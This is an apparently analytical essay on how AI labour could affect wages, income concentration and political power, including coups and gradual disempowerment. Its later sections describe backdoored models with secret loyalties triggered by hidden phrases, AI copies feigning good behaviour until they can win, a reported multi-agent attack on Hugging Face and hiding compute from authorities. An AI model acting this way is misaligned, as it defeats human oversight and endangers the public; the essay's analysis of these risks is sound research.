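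Most firms can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. A simple model of this is output = √(A × B), where A and B are the numbers of workers on each task. The table compares the cases, with pay measured in units of the product.

| | Output | Pay per person | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI workers | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 900 AI workers do A only, no flexibility | 100 | 1.0 | nearly 100% |
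| 900 AI workers do A only, some flexibility | 300 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 900 AI workers do A and B | 500 | 0.5 | 10% |

In each of the last three rows, an actor with a tenth of the AI workers directs 9 per cent of all workers. Weighted by pay, its share of labour is close to zero without flexibility, 5 per cent with some flexibility, and 9 per cent when AI can do both tasks. Head counts therefore overstate the weight of an AI workforce until AI can do every task. In the example, the last step of automation raises output by two-thirds and cuts people's pay by two-thirds, so a long period of rising wages would be poor evidence about what happens afterwards.

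Machines have so far been closer to the middle rows. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. They argue that if AI leaves some important work to people, demand for that work will soar, and labour's share of income could even rise.

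Researchers disagree about whether any such work will remain. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of athletes, whose work has value partly because a human is struggling to do it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, replies to this kind of objection with the example of an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. He suggests that few people would insist on a human therapist if the AI were that much better, but accepts that the AI might take too much compute to be worth running.

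### Wages tied to compute

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, asks what happens to pay under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the point when compute can do all economically valuable work. In his model, each kind of work takes a certain amount of compute to replicate, which may be small for bookkeeping and enormous for therapy. Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

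He divides work into two types. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, doesn't have to. Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back an ever larger supply of AI labour. They may leave some supplementary work to people.

If all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with a simple formula:

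**output = *A* × (compute + compute needed to replicate all human workers)**

*A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. People earn *A* times the compute it would take to replace them in the most compute-intensive task they can do. If replacing a plumber for an hour uses compute that could otherwise have produced $50 worth of goods, the plumber earns $50 an hour. The same limit applies to supplementary work, since firms would automate it if people charged more than the compute would cost.

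Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps rising with compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If replacing any worker takes the same amount of compute, that share equals the human workforce divided by the human and AI workforces combined. Human workers would receive half of all income when the two workforces were equal, and 9 per cent a year later if the AI workforce grew tenfold. An owner of 10 per cent of the compute would receive 5 per cent of all income at first and 9.1 per cent a year later. These income shares match the shares of labour in the first table, except while there are still bottlenecks that only people can clear.

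Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no automation by computer. If a hundredth of all workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce a hundredth of the old output. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already be adding at least that much where they are.

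The argument covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that it applies to the present, because today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from partial to full automation might leave workers worse off. They cite David Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when automation takes over mainly the most expert tasks in a job.

If an AI programmer costs $800 a day, no human programmer can charge more than that for the same work. A fivefold fall in the compute needed for programming would lower this wage limit to $160 if the price of compute stayed the same. But if AI becomes five times cheaper at every kind of work, each unit of compute produces five times as much and its price rises to match, so in Restrepo's model the limit stays at $800. Programmers lose most if AI improves faster at programming than at everything else. This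 is a realistic worry because the steepest measured price falls are for mathematics and other work that a computer can check.

How suddenly automation affects workers depends on what limits it. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move gradually to the rest. If model capability is the limit, firms automate each task as soon as a model can do it, and pay can jump up or down. Workers with skills that AI still lacks earn large premiums, which disappear once AI can do every task those workers can.

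Because the cost of a new capability falls fast at first, the gradual kind of transition could be short for office work. It may take much longer for other work. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already automate, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### When wages could fall below subsistence

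Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic about wages. He puts the chance that they will fall below what a person needs to survive at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses based on an argument about scarcity. If AI can do all work, including physical work, then adding AI workers has the same effect as adding people, and each extra worker adds less output when machines, buildings or land are scarce.

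He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, which are typical textbook values, it is

**output = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.4**

A worker's wage is what one more worker adds to output, so it is proportional to *A* × (*K*/*L*)^0.4. If technology (*A*) and capital (*K*) stay the same, adding as many AI workers as there are human workers doubles labour (*L*) and lowers wages by 24 per cent. With ten times as many AI workers as people, wages are 62 per cent lower than with none. Barnett thinks this could happen because chips are easier to multiply than, say, railways.

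For wages to fall to subsistence, say from $100 a day to $3, labour would have to grow far more, about 6,400-fold, with no extra capital. Investors would have strong reasons to build machines and factories long before that. If capital grew as fast as labour, wages would return to their old level. Technology would probably improve as well, and Barnett accepts that this could keep wages up for many years.

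His long-run case depends on things nobody can make more of, such as land. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at around 5 per cent. If that share stayed fixed, multiplying both labour and capital by 11 would lower wages by only 11 per cent, and multiplying them by a trillion would lower wages by 75 per cent. The share would have to rise a lot for wages to fall to subsistence soon. It might eventually, since Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100 per cent if people ever fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance that wages fall that far within 20 years therefore seems to depend mostly on a shortage of machines and infrastructure.

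He also argues that technology can't solve the problem forever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is persuasive about the very distant future but has little bearing on the next century.

In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would die and labour would become scarcer. With AI workers, the minimum is what it costs to run one. A working day of GPT-5's labour on METR's software tasks cost roughly $8 to $80 in 2025. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the same work would cost between 8 cents and $3.20 two years later. Nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day, according to UN News, so AI could soon undercut even the poorest workers on such tasks. People could still earn more from other work, as long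 as some remained.

Economists often argue that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to AI. Barnett agrees that this could let people find work, but points out that it doesn't determine how much the work would pay. If using farmland for data centres were more profitable than growing food, food might cost more than a person could earn. Restrepo grants that his argument about total wages fails when there is competition for land and other finite resources, but adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. This would protect landowners, but not necessarily people who have only their labour to sell.

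Low wages don't necessarily mean poverty, as Barnett stresses, since people can also live on dividends, government payments or charity.

### Advantages of size

In Restrepo's end state, output grows at the same rate as compute. Output grows faster than compute in Epoch AI's model of training once and deploying many times, where doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output if the exponent *b* is 1.

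Epoch AI applies this to an imaginary economy in which AI workers make only chips and every new chip is put to use. Half the chips train models and the other half run them. When the stock of chips doubles, training compute doubles too, which doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The model assumes that chips never wear out and that adding workers never makes the others less productive, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Restrepo finds no such explosive growth even when AI does all the science, mainly because he assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate. Thompson and colleagues call for models in which the economy has to produce its own compute, and they doubt that compute can keep growing as it has while chip technology nears physical limits.

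Increasing returns could also favour large companies. Suppose ten companies each have one unit of training compute and one of inference compute. With *b* at 1, each produces 1 unit of output, or 10 in total. If they merged, they would have 10 units of each kind and produce 100. They would also produce 100 if they trained one model together and ran it separately, because each would then produce 10. Companies that share models through open release or licensing can therefore get much of the benefit of size without one company controlling all the AI workers.

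The costs of managing people have also limited the size of companies. Information gets lost between departments, and staff avoid work when nobody is looking. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that both problems may be much smaller with AI, because agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers may be able to train them not to shirk. A company can also use the data its agents produce to improve all its copies, so its costs may fall as it grows. Skills learned in one industry might then help it enter another. Hadfield and Koh offer these as possibilities for economists to study, and warn that monitoring may remain expensive because developers can't be sure what goals their agents have.

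### Who gets the income

If most income goes to compute and other capital, the distribution of income depends on who owns that capital. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 per cent of income in rich countries. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of household-held shares in public companies, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. If all capital were that concentrated, the top 1 per cent would receive about 16 per cent of national income from capital if capital's share of income were 30 per cent, and 54 per cent if it were 100 per cent. Capital today is somewhat less concentrated than shares because many people own a house, but a modest house is of little use for building or running AI.

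The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated machines, returns fell and wages rose, because the machines needed workers. Once machines no longer need workers, accumulating them stops having this effect. If one fortune grows 10 per cent a year and another 8 per cent, the ratio between them doubles in 38 years. At rates of 50 and 40 per cent, it doubles in ten years. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up, since they have grown by combining imported equipment with underused labour.

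Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes that capital's share has to reach 100 per cent. Reaching it would require either a perfect substitute for every kind of human work or returns that stay high enough to encourage more investment however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top, an investment has to earn 33 per cent a year. If returns fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, and its share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

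Albrecht is right that easier substitution alone doesn't take labour's share of income to zero, but income could still be highly concentrated. If capital ownership were as concentrated as that of American shares, a capital share of 80 per cent would give the top 1 per cent 43 per cent of all income.

Competition between AI companies wouldn't solve this problem either. It would reduce their profit margins, as falling prices suggest it already has, and pass the savings to customers. Trammell and Patel note that the profits from new technologies have mostly gone to owners of things that complement them, rather than to the developers. But Restrepo's model assumes perfectly competitive markets, and most income in it still goes to the owners of compute. Compute is scarce, so it earns a return even when nobody has a monopoly.

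Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax and capital income is taxed at 50 per cent, investments must earn 10 per cent before tax. Projects that earn less don't go ahead, so workers have less equipment and lower wages.

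This objection is strong while production still needs both people and machines. It is much weaker in Restrepo's end state, where each extra unit of compute adds the same output and wages don't depend on how much compute there is. A tax at that point would slow growth without lowering wages, but a heavy tax early in the transition could hurt the people it was meant to help.

Owners can also move their capital abroad. At a 5 per cent return, an investor who puts all new investment in a low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel concede that fast growth would therefore make international coordination more necessary and more difficult. Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but a land tax can't raise more than the land earns.

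Wider share ownership would address the concentration directly. About 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Those who owned some had limited access to young AI companies, because ordinary investors can rarely buy into a company before it lists on a stock exchange. Unlisted firms held 19 per cent of American corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8 per cent in 2000. They suggest making it easier for companies to list and for small savers to pool their money. These measures would help people who have money to invest, but about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

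### Receiving income and directing work

The people who receive income from AI labour can be different from those who control it. A pensioner whose fund holds Google shares receives some of the income from Google's AI workers but can't assign them tasks. A law firm that rents AI workers does assign them tasks, but may own none of the chips they run on. If a government gave every citizen an equal share of a company with 10 per cent of the AI workforce, each would receive the same income from it, but the company's managers could still direct all of those workers.

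Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare proposals for sharing the gains by how much control they give people.

| Proposal | What people receive | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Who governs, and so how the state taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital that the state owns | The same, and through the state, how to vote its shares |
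| Universal basic capital | Income from shares of their own | How to vote those shares, if they carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Income from machines of their own | Whether particular machines run at all |

Shares have an advantage over cash payments because they keep paying if the company moves abroad, whereas a government can lose the tax revenue that funds a basic income. But owning shares individually may give people less influence than owning them through a public fund, because millions of small shareholders may never agree, while the fund could cast all their votes together.

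Governments could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. Trammell and Ho give several reasons that might not be enough. People might save too little, because they are used to living on wages. Small investors might get worse returns than a large fund. Widely held capital might also protect everyone, including people who would rather have spent the money, from a few very rich owners.

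Kill switches are the only proposal in the table that would give individuals direct power over the machines. An owner could redirect, shut down or even destroy a piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho admit the idea may sound cartoonish and that devices for destroying critical infrastructure would be very dangerous. They include it mainly to show how far control could go. Shareholder votes give much weaker control, since shareholders usually choose the directors and leave the daily work to managers.

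Even large owners may control less than they appear to. Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to make the investment decisions while people collect the returns. A reader commenting on their essay argues that, because AI systems would have better information, they could end up with the capital too, leaving people with almost none. AI systems can't legally own property today, so either the law would have to change or human owners would have to keep legal title but stop making the decisions.

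## Arguments about political power

The main political worry about AI workers is that, unlike people, they might never refuse an order. The argument has four steps:

1. Ruling a country or running a large company takes the work of many people.
2. Those people can refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike, so their leaders have to keep enough of them willing.
3. AI instances may become able to do the same work, and may do whatever their director tells them.
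4. Whoever directs enough AI instances will then need the consent of far fewer people.

The history is hard to dispute, since even dictators have needed guards and tax collectors. The claim about AI, which depends on four conditions, is more doubtful. There must be enough AI instances, and they must be good at the particular work, which includes guarding prisons as well as writing memos. They must also follow orders that many people would refuse, and those who would resist must not have a comparable AI workforce.

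### How many people have to agree

Suppose a government needs 1 million workers but could get by with 800,000 if the rest refused. Its leaders must then keep 800,000 people willing to work. If AI instances can do any of the jobs, each instance lowers that number by one, and with 800,000 instances the government could keep running even if all its staff refused. At tenfold growth a year, the AI workforce would go from 80,000 to 800,000 in twelve months. The leaders would still need about 350,000 people after nine months but none three months later, so the staff would lose most of their leverage in the last few months.

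Real jobs are less interchangeable. If no AI can replace the 2,000 technicians who keep the power grid running, those technicians can still block decisions by refusing to work. They may gain influence as everyone else loses it, much as scarce workers can earn more when AI does the other tasks.

The number of AI systems is the best measured of the four conditions, and so far it has mattered least. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's chips could have run 7 million AI workers in 2025. That is more than three times the roughly 2 million active and reserve members of the American armed forces, but nobody could have run an army with those AI workers.

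Copies of one model tend to behave alike, which makes obedience more important. If 500 people know about a plot and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot stays secret less than 1 per cent of the time. If 500 copies of a model all make the same choice, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they choose to expose the plot, it stays secret 99 per cent of the time. Similarly, if a model reliably refuses illegal orders, every copy refuses them. Developers already train commercial models to refuse some requests, so whoever controls the training decides in advance what the whole workforce will refuse.

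### Coups with AI workers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy, and describes three mechanisms.

In one scenario, a head of government or a military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. This would require many AI systems with broad capabilities, because they would have to do most of the jobs a state depends on. The replacement would also be hard to hide, so a legislature could forbid it while people still staffed the army.

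*Secret loyalties* would be harder to notice. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to serve him while appearing to serve its customers. If the model passed its security tests and an army installed it in robots, the robots could later turn on the government. The number of instances matters little here, since a thousand in the right places could do more than a million answering customer emails. If AI systems come to do most of the work of training their successors, a disloyal model could also pass on its loyalty without any engineer knowing.

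The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. Insiders at a company or in government might be the only people able to use a system far better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Fast growth matters most for this mechanism, because a lead of a few months could be enough if AI research had sped up. Developers already restrict some models to their own staff or a few testers, but current models are far less capable than the argument requires.

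A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that attempting such a coup makes it much easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take power. The plotter has to trust the systems to carry out the takeover and can't easily have people monitor them while they do it. This risk might deter a careful person, but people who attempt coups are used to accepting large risks.

### Losing influence without a coup

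In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. They argue that people steer the economy, culture and the state both deliberately, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and by being needed. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its people, and one that needs soldiers has a reason to listen to their families. They think this second kind of influence may be more important. It is also easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a state that didn't need its people.

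AI would weaken people's influence over government wherever it replaced them. If AI labour produced most of the taxable income, a government would lose less by neglecting schools. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that relied on machines would not face that risk. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help. Elections might continue while politicians took most of their advice from AI systems that few people understood.

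Surveillance is one kind of state work for which there is already enough AI capacity. If a government recorded 10,000 words a day from each of 100 million people, it would collect about 1.3 trillion tokens a day. Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 104 trillion a day, so reading all the recorded speech would take little more than 1 per cent of that volume. The government would still need recording equipment and people to make arrests.

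Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against the public as well as for it. People might notice a problem and use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for a government that taxes AI companies. But companies can also use their money to shape laws and attitudes, as tobacco companies did. Kulveit and colleagues add that a correction can create a new dependence. If most people live on payments from the state, the state has leverage over them, and they have lost the leverage that came from paying taxes. Competition also discourages companies and countries from keeping people in charge, because they may lose to rivals that don't.

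The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that rights disappear once the reasons for granting them do. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most European countries did so after the Cold War, without taking the vote away from anyone. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those states still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. That is true, but it doesn't show whether rights would last five years or a century after states stopped needing people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers, and the paper gives no estimate.

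*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Progress might be interrupted, because advanced chips depend on a long international supply chain, and a society whose courts and markets had stopped working for people could have trouble maintaining it. However, the scenario doesn't require institutions to become less efficient, since they could run very well while serving somebody else's purposes.

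### The comparison with oil states

The closest thing to historical evidence comes from countries that depend on oil or minerals. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to such a resource. A government funded by oil or minerals earns little by educating people or helping them start businesses, and many such governments have neglected their citizens. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that depend on AI income to have the same incentives. They think the effect could be stronger, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace the people who guard and administer the state.

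One suggestion is to watch where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to grow about 3.3-fold to reach Norway's share and 23-fold to reach Saudi Arabia's. The number of AI workers is a poor guide to how soon that could happen. Most of the growth in their number comes with falling prices, so ten times as many workers would bring in far less than ten times as much tax.

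Oil states have also turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolts less of a threat, and that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop later.

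For rich democracies, the most relevant case is Norway, which has put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. They treat Norway as a narrow path that few countries could follow. Still, the countries with most of the frontier AI companies and chips start out much closer to Norway in 1970 than to Equatorial Guinea, so the comparison is less alarming for them than the word "curse" suggests. (It is more alarming for countries that have neither strong institutions nor any chips.)

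A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. The reader also doubts that a handful of owners with roughly equal AI systems would form a stable order. To this reader, the scenario seems to assume that AI stops improving at a point where it can do every job but is not yet dangerous in itself.

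### When nobody gives the orders

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems worked together against people. He leaves aside why they might do so and assumes they have only roughly human ability. He estimates that the chips used for training could run several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and that those copies could earn money to rent more chips. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

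An AI workforce can grow fast enough at a fixed capability level to make the numbers plausible. The comparison is weaker in assuming that all the copies are on the same side. A hundred million instances that each follow a different customer's instructions are no more a single force than a hundred million office workers are. But copies of one model share whatever goals or faults their training gave them, and they can exchange messages much faster than people can. Agents have already acted together without orders on a small scale. About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

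Karnofsky expects a hostile AI population to behave like rebels before a civil war, mostly cooperating until it has a good chance of winning. This makes his scenario hard to test, because good behaviour could come from either safe or hostile AIs. It is also a reason to study how models behave when they believe nobody is watching, instead of waiting for incidents.

### Soldiers, data centres and rivals

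One objection to all these arguments is that a government rests on physical force, and AI instances have no bodies. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI that has no body but can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, though the speed of the physical world may limit it. Karnofsky adds that AI systems could pay, deceive or threaten people to get them to do physical work. But robots have to be built in factories and can't be produced by a software update. As long as soldiers and police are human, their power to refuse orders remains the strongest check on a coup. It is a much weaker check on gradual disempowerment, which can begin with taxes, administration and advice.

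Data centres are another reason for doubt, because they are large, use a lot of electricity, and are located where some government can enter them or cut them off. This is a strong check on companies, at least for now, but it weakens for any fixed capability level as software improves. On Epoch AI's median estimate, 1 million AI workers at GPT-5's level needed about 69,000 H100 equivalents in 2025. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same workforce would need about 7,600 after two years and 2,500 after three. At 1.1 kilowatts each, 2,500 would draw less than 3 megawatts, which is small enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building. Karnofsky similarly argues that hostile AI could have human allies rent property and servers in their own names.

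State jurisdiction over data centres does not protect against misuse by the state. If a government can take over the data centres on its territory, its leader may be better placed to misuse them than any technology executive. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the objection shifts much of the worry from those companies to the US government.

Rival owners could also check one another. The five frontier developers each used between 4 and 11 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so none had more than a small part of the potential workforce. If one of them tried to seize power, the others could help the government find hacked systems or expose propaganda. This works only if the rivals are willing to resist and the government has arranged in time to use their systems. Karnofsky points out that it would do little against AI systems that cooperated across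 companies, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of people.

Competition makes a coup harder, because no one has a monopoly on AI workers. But it also pushes every company and government to hand more decisions to AI, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence. A policy that reduces one of these risks can therefore increase the other.

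Finally, fast growth might spread a capability as quickly as it concentrates it. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months on most measures, and the price of a given capability has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. Ordinary organisations can therefore soon afford capabilities that only a leading developer could run at first. But faster growth also gives institutions less time to respond. If a law takes two years to pass, an AI workforce that grows tenfold a year will be 100 times its original size by then.

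### What each remedy would change

The proposed remedies act on different conditions of the argument, so the best one depends on which danger it is meant to address.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access to models | How long one actor has a capability to itself | Shares of compute |
| A cap on one actor's share of compute | The size of its AI workforce compared with its rivals' | The growth of that workforce |
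| Audits for hidden loyalties | Whether AI instances secretly serve someone | Open obedience to a leader |
| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | What outsiders know, and how many people can object | Who makes the final decision |
| Slower automated research | How fast software efficiency grows | Growth from new chips |

*Wider access.* *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same comparison with oil states as Drago and Laine and concludes that AI should be available to everyone. But the capabilities most useful for a coup, such as hacking, are also useful to criminals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing the strongest systems with several institutions that can check one another. A parliament's investigators and the courts could then use a model as good as the government's without anyone putting it on the internet.

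One proposal is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier of an army's AI has a 5 per cent chance of delivering a secretly disloyal model. With one supplier, the chance that the whole army is compromised is 5 per cent. With three, that chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least part of the army is compromised rises to 14 per cent. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if the loyal part of the army could stop the disloyal part.

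*Compute caps.* Capping each actor's share of compute would directly limit concentration, but it would protect people only by keeping rivals in place. The world's chips could have run about 220 million AI workers at GPT-5's level at the start of 2026. An actor limited to 10 per cent would have had 22 million, and 220 million a year later at tenfold growth. If those workers could do government jobs, either number would be enough to staff any government. A cap would also have to count rented chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. An American rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of compute to a Chinese company. The rule isn't a cap, and it is too new to show how well a government can police rentals. Limiting a country's own most successful companies would be politically much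 harder than restricting foreign ones.

Testing an AI model may not reveal a hidden loyalty, because a disloyal model could behave normally until it read a secret phrase. Five words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10²⁰ different phrases, too many for an auditor to try. Auditors would also have to inspect the training data, the record of who changed what, and any AI systems that helped with the training. Even a perfect audit for hidden loyalties wouldn't help with a model that openly obeys a president. Preventing a president from misusing such a model would require a rule about which orders it must refuse, and a way to stop the president from changing that rule.

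Outside evaluators, who have access to a laboratory but don't work for it, can restore some of what the consent argument says would be lost, because they can object and tell others. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. How much evaluators help depends heavily on the details, especially whether they can see models that a company uses only internally and whether they can publish without its permission.

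Investigators have already had this kind of access briefly. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to study the July attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI could redact the report but, except where noted, removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation was useful, but the incident was already known. Finding a hidden loyalty or an undisclosed model would take evaluators who were permanently on site.

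### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a broader voluntary commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

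The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

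At a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the external auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. The government's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

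These commitments mostly address AI systems that act without direction, since the controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and models that break into other systems. They do much less to constrain people who direct AI workers. None of the four layers limits a company's compute or gives rivals access to its models. An external auditor might notice a secret loyalty, but the published descriptions of the accord don't include a check for one. The board committee is a weak safeguard where the chief executive controls the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes.

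### Slowing down

A slowdown in automated AI research would lower the growth rate itself. If the AI workforce grew only through more and better chips, it would match the human workforce about two and a half years later than at tenfold growth, which could be enough time to pass laws and test audits. A slowdown would also reduce the advantage a leading developer could gain from improvements it kept to itself.

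One company can't achieve this alone, because it would mainly be giving its lead to a competitor. In his essay, Amodei therefore also called for coordination within the industry and between countries, which is harder to arrange than hosting an evaluator. But if the leading companies agree on who may train what, they have to share information and settle disputes, which could weaken the rivalry that makes a coup difficult. A government that enforced the agreement would also gain power over all of them.

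More time alone would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests as fast as AI systems negotiate. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies will try to get around it.
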